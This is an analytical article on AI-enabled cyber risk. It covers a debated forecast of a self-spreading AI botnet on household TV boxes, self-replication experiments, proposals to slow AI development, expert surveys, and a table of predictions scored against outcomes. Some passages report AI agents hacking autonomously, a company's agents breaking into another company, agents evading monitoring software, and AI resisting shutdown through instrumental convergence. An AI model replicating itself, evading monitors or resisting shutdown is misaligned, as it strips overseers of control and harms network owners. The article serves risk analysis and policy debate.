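If the botnet doubled every three days, it would grow from one group of 15 boxes to two million devices in 17 doublings, or 51 days. Three days is only a guess at what "days" means, and at a week per doubling the same growth would take about four months. Defenders would have time to respond if they noticed, but few people monitor their television's network traffic.

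### The argument in October

Practitioners were mostly unimpressed. Martin called Anthropic's post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). He said getting a small model to run on cheap TVs was not a security crisis.

According to The Dispute Index, Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiments had shown no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that Anthropic had engineered the setup to succeed. He was largely right about self-replication and hacking in Anthropic's network test. The model in charge didn't copy itself, and getting into a device that needs no login takes little if any hacking. But Palisade had shown both in May, with planted flaws, so his criticism applies more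 to Anthropic's test than to the idea of a self-spreading AI botnet.

Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was troubled by the prospect of a worm that could improvise. Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, took a middle position. She told Reuters that recent revelations about rogue AI made it reasonable to consider models spreading by themselves, but warned against treating this as a prediction. She said nobody yet knew how likely it was: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

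Ji's position fits the evidence well, because the experiments weakened some objections considerably and barely affected others. The variety of hardware and systems is probably the weakest obstacle now. Small models could handle most of the hardware that Anthropic tried, and Guan and colleagues' worm spread across several kinds of system. Cost is also a much weaker objection, since a worm can run on its victims' machines. Tait's objection now concerns the size of the most useful models, and its strength depends on how quickly small models improve.

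Martin's questions about survival, monitoring and law enforcement remain almost unanswered. RepliBench treated staying on a computer for a long time as a separate ability, and the main results from Palisade and Anthropic are about getting onto machines. An AI worm would also be easy to spot. At one byte per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 8 gigabytes, thousands of times more than typical malware. An internet provider could notice files that size moving between household devices.

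People built the Kimwolf botnet of two million devices without an AI model that moved from device to device, which suggests that cheap devices are poorly monitored. Yet the internet kept working, so even a botnet of that size falls far short of a takeover. Amodei's critics still have good reason to reject the phrase "the entire internet", but they have less reason to dismiss the possibility of a large AI-run botnet.

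The argument also assumes that the AI itself has to spread. Sabin reported that researchers at the company Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could take over accounts on the Chinese messaging app WeChat and spread to the users' contacts without anyone clicking on anything. With a worm like this, the AI can stay with the attacker, and the worm itself can be small, fast, ordinary software. Tait's and Lee's objections have little force against such an attack. It is less dramatic than an AI nobody can switch off, but it is probably a nearer danger.

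### Slower development or tighter control

Amodei concluded that companies should keep making models more capable, but more slowly. He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of employees, much as some bank regulators place supervisors inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei thought that spending an extra year or two on making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk.

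He had some support from Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, a competitor. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

Some safety researchers thought Amodei was asking for too little. After Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require a deal with China. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

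Slowing down is also hard to define. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that no one knew what pacing meant or how to do it. On the same day, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that companies report how they use their computing power, that an independent auditor check the reports, and that research on making models more capable use no more than 15% of that power. They estimated that starting in January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by a year, and thought this was probably not enough by itself.

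Practitioners drew more familiar conclusions. Hartman wanted companies to monitor agents and restrict their permissions, and others who spoke to Johnson pointed to the lack of federal oversight and truly independent review. They saw the July incidents as a failure by companies and regulators to use controls they already had. Anthropic's July incident supports this view, because checking whether the test machines could reach the internet would have prevented it.

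The two sides agree more about outside scrutiny than their tone suggests. The Decoder reported that METR wants AI companies to log every case of agents misbehaving and open the most serious ones to independent investigation. Security teams do something similar after a break-in. A good reason not to leave this scrutiny to the companies is that, according to Live in the Future, Anthropic had removed self-replication from its own safety thresholds three months before Palisade published its results.

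Neither set of remedies does much about models that are already public. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so slower progress at Anthropic or OpenAI won't make it unavailable, and permissions inside those companies don't apply to it. Slower progress might delay the small models that Zhou and Freeman are worried about, if small models improve partly by learning from large ones. Ending sales of TV boxes that never receive security updates would be a more direct defence against a botnet of household devices. It would have been worth doing against Kimwolf, even if no AI ever runs on such a botnet.

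## What experts say when asked, and how earlier predictions fared

No one can judge Amodei's botnet forecast until well into 2027. Until then, people who can't weigh the technical evidence themselves have to rely on what experts think. Researchers and institutes have asked experts in several ways, and some older predictions can now be checked.

### The roundtable of July 2025

On 17 July 2025, about fifty people from AI, security and policy met at the National Press Club in Washington. The Federation of American Scientists held the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and helped fund the event. Despite that sponsor, participants broadly agreed that attackers had adopted AI only incrementally, and that it had improved their existing techniques without giving them fundamentally new ones.

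Participants were much more worried about the future. At the time, AI agents succeeded half the time on software tasks that took about an hour, and participants warned against taking that limit as a sign of safety. They also noted that AI systems had so far bypassed safeguards only in controlled experiments. Almost exactly a year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By August 2026, Meta had also disclosed autonomous hacking, according to ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026).

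Several participants expected AI to help defenders find and fix flaws so quickly that attackers would switch from attacking software to deceiving people with faked voices and impersonation. So far AI has sped up finding flaws far more than fixing them, as curl's maintainers have experienced. Participants had identified part of the reason when they said that compliance rules, the cost of fitting new tools into old systems and too many alerts held back defenders' use of AI more than any technical limit did.

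Oliver Stephenson's background paper for the meeting described the recurring disagreement between AI researchers and specialists. It gave two examples: an AI pioneer who expected too much of AI in radiology, and an astrophysicist who expected too little of it in Go. These show that either side can be badly wrong, but not how often each is.

Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, while radiology is a job inside a hospital. Getting an exploit to run is more like Go, because the attacker finds out at once whether it worked. Extorting money from a haulage company is more like radiology. If the comparison holds, AI researchers should be better at predicting what models can do, and specialists at predicting how much damage follows.

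### Nine experts and one ransomware gang

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked security experts to quantify the steps between a test result and real damage. The paper describes a gang of about ten people with roughly $1 million to spend. The gang breaks into companies with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public web application, copies their data, encrypts their files and collects about $100,000. The haulage company would have been a fairly typical victim.

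The experts estimated how the gang's prospects would change if it had an AI model that could solve a particular test problem and every easier one. The problems came from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop led by superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, and answered again.

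Murray and colleagues combined the answers like this:

expected yearly damage = number of gangs × attacks per gang per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of several steps, such as getting in and moving to other machines. Experts estimated each probability assuming the previous step had worked, so the calculation doesn't treat the steps as independent.

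Total harm is the number of gangs multiplied by the attacks per gang, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage per successful attack, so experts can agree on the chance of success and still disagree widely about harm. If one expert thinks AI will double each of the other three factors and another expects no change in them, the first expert's estimate of total harm will be eight times the second's.

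The real experts disagreed in much this way. Their estimates of the number of attacks and the damage varied far more than their estimates of probabilities, and the gap widened as the imagined AI got better. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attacks has no such limit. But the experts also often gave business reasons. Some thought the hardest part of entering the ransomware trade wasn't technical, and pointed out that the group LockBit had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers could use old, public ransomware code, although victims may not take an unknown gang's threats seriously. The experts also disagreed about whether gangs would want to launch many more attacks, given the attention this might attract.

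The experts agreed more about the gang's chance of getting in. It started at 60%, and many thought that a model able to solve the hardest problems could bring it close to 100%. Opinions varied more on moving through the network, partly because an AI that tries many things may set off alarms. Discussion of the final step, encrypting the files, was surprisingly pessimistic: only backups or strong monitoring would stop the gang, and most companies of this size have neither. The security experts expected strikingly little of detection here, given how much faith practitioners put in it.

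Ransom negotiation was one of the most disputed steps. A model that writes excellent code may negotiate poorly, and police forces have professional negotiators.

Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of numbers and damage were up to 70% lower. As a result, the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times Claude's. Claude sometimes predicted less danger from a more capable AI, even though that AI could do everything the weaker one could. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) also reported that models rated general security risks lower than human experts did. Among the humans, more experienced professionals gave higher ratings, so experience doesn't seem to make people complacent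 about familiar risks.

Murray and colleagues rightly warn against using the ransomware figures as a forecast. Only nine of the 43 experts they approached took part, and one gave an estimate three times lower than the starting value, apparently having overlooked it. The exercise is more useful for showing where the experts disagreed. They disagreed most about an AI that could solve the hardest problems. Such an AI was hypothetical in 2025, but models like GPT-6 Astra have probably reached this level, so the experts' least certain estimates are now the relevant ones.

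### What AI experts worry about

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk between September and November 2025. This was a Delphi study, in which participants saw each other's anonymous answers and could revise their own over three rounds. When asked for their top three concerns over the next five years, 26.8% of the experts included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk and about twice the 12.5% expected from random picking.

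Experts who claimed relevant knowledge gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, or 12% if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The NotPetya cyberattack caused about $10 billion in losses, well below that financial threshold.

The 21% covers biological, chemical and autonomous weapons as well as cyberattacks, so it does not show how worried the experts were about cyberattacks in particular. Experts qualified through their work on AI risk and governance, and needed no security experience. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers, and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than superforecasters do. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting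 Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June, both groups thought a major harmful event caused by AI was more likely than not by 2050.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of AI experts. Of 1,090 people invited, 111 replied, most of them academics. About 63% of respondents knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. Safety researchers strongly disagreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, averaging 1.29 out of 5 for agreement, while academics averaged 2.93.

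Learning about safety research may make people worry more, but people who already worry are also more likely to read it. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that Field belonged to. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about practical machine learning. A security practitioner could instead survey safety researchers on how intruders move through a network or how analysts handle alerts, and might find that the most worried knew the least about these subjects.

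### No survey of both communities

No published survey appears to have asked safety researchers and security practitioners the same questions about AI cyber risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) covers only one side. It reports urgent concern about catastrophic risks from AI among the 111 national security practitioners surveyed. The Future of Life Institute supported this project too.

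In the survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 87% of respondents named AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. Chief executives worried most about fraud and had become more concerned about AI vulnerabilities, while security chiefs still worried about ransomware and weaknesses in their suppliers. A practitioner can believe that AI is the fastest-growing risk and still think another risk is bigger.

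*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyze arguments about AI that guests had made on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about current facts. Yann LeCun argued that new technology has always produced countermeasures, in a long game of cat and mouse. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI permanently, said that people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but not from an existential catastrophe.

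The dispute over cyber risk looks similar, except that safety researchers and practitioners do disagree about current facts, such as how many attackers use AI, because much of the evidence is in private logs.

### Predictions and what became of them

Some of the most specific warnings came from practitioners, eleven days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Otto (2026) interviewed three of them at a San Francisco security conference in March for *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*. Kevin Mandia founded Mandiant and now has an AI security company, Armadin. Alex Stamos has been chief security officer at several large technology companies, and Morgan Adamski was executive director of US Cyber Command. They expected two to three years of upheaval, because AI was finding flaws far faster than defenders could fix them. They are at least as experienced as Amodei's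 critics, and they were alarmed six months before his essay.

Stamos said AI companies already had thousands of flaws that they lacked the capacity to check or repair, and Anthropic's figures in May confirmed this. He thought AI might be able to write sophisticated exploits on demand in another six months to a year. He said it might match EternalBlue within a year. The US National Security Agency developed that exploit, and WannaCry and NotPetya used it after it leaked in 2017.

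Mandia said that Armadin's agents could evade the monitoring software on a company's computers in under an hour. That is hard to reconcile with Irregular's tests in September, in which GPT-6 Astra failed about half of the evasion tasks. Armadin's agents may be better at evasion, but Mandia has a product to sell and outsiders can't check his claim.

Others shared the trio's view of the near term. In *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks*, the US National Academies judged that AI would probably favour attackers at first, though investment could later shift the advantage to defenders. According to Fadilpašić's *'Act now'* (2026), the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned in June that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away.

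By contrast, *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (Reuters, 2026) reported on 20 May that the early fears were looking overstated and that security professionals had reacted in a more measured way than governments.

The table covers the position in early December 2026.

| Who and when | Judgement or prediction | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
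| Roundtable, July 2025 | Attackers' use of AI is incremental | None; a view of the present | Right at the time; attacks have since become faster and cheaper, mostly with familiar methods |
| Some roundtable participants, July 2025 | AI will fix flaws so fast that attackers turn to tricking people | "Coming years" | Not so far |
| Stamos, March 2026 | AI writes sophisticated exploits on demand | September 2026 to March 2027 | Came true early, in April |
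| Stamos, March 2026 | AI writes exploits as good as EternalBlue | March 2027 | Open, but close |
| Mandia, March 2026 | A "perfect storm" for attackers | March 2027 to March 2028 | Open; AI-assisted attacks rose in autumn |
| Mandia, Stamos and Adamski, March 2026 | Two to three years of upheaval | March 2028 to March 2029 | Open |
| Security professionals in Reuters, May 2026 | Fears about Mythos are overstated | None | Looked right until September |
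| Five Eyes, June 2026 | Models specialised for attacks | "Months" | Partly right: in September OpenAI rated a general-purpose model Critical for hacking |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet | March to September 2027 | Open |
| Experts in Johnson, September 2026 | Familiar security controls can largely contain AI agents | None | Open |
| Richard Horne of the NCSC, November 2026 | A possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents | "Months" | Open |

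Stamos deserves less credit for his early success than the table suggests. Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws by 7 April, so when he spoke, a laboratory had almost certainly already built what he was predicting. Forecasters outside the AI companies will often predict capabilities that already exist, so their predictions will come true sooner than they expect.

His EternalBlue prediction is still unresolved. The closest match so far is Mythos Preview's FreeBSD exploit, but FreeBSD runs on far fewer computers than Windows, which EternalBlue targeted.

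Stamos also predicted that once Chinese open models matched the American models of March, "every 19-year-old in St. Petersburg" would have the abilities of an elite vulnerability researcher. By July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 could occasionally take over AISI's whole simulated company, but it was still poor at writing exploits. The person who attacked South Korean banks, mostly using Chinese models, is perhaps the closest case so far to what Stamos described, but that attacker relied on methods from the 1990s, well below the level of elite research.

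Those who were sceptical in May were right for about four months. The autumn attacks then made their view look premature, although there is no sign that the attacks depended on Mythos, which few people could use. Six weeks without a disaster was too little time to show how attackers would use the next models.

Several of these predictions are too vague to be proven wrong. Amodei said what "could" happen, and the experts who trust familiar controls gave no date by which those controls should have worked. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) is easier to check. It asked 67 forecasters whether such an attack would seriously disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* likewise asked whether OpenAI would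 rate a model at least Medium for hacking by the end of 2025. The answer was yes, and nine months later the company gave its first Critical rating.

The table isn't a fair measure of either community's accuracy, because journalists prefer bold forecasts and few people announce that they expect nothing much to happen. Still, most of the predictions about what AI could do have come true on time or early. Most of the predictions about damage are unresolved, and these are the ones the two communities disagree about.

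### Who changed their mind

People who changed their minds usually did so because of something they saw in their own work. Firefox's developers and curl's Daniel Stenberg both came to respect AI tools after the tools found real flaws in their software. Mandia's alarm also came from experience. "When you build the offense, it scares the heck out of you," he told Otto.

People who work on AI have revised their views in both directions. Jason Clinton of Anthropic backed down from his 2024 claim about how well a model could find flaws. Ajeya Cotra of METR decided in March 2026, perhaps too hastily, that her forecast had been much too low.

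The NCSC's change of advice in December is the clearest case of practitioners responding to a laboratory test. But the agency already worked with AISI and had just reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, so the test confirmed an existing concern. Anthropic's October experiments with TV boxes did not persuade Ciaran Martin, who used to run the agency and had no such reason to trust them. Evaluators might convince a sceptical practitioner more easily by testing a model on the practitioner's own network, with the usual defenders on duty, than by publishing another graph of rising model performance.
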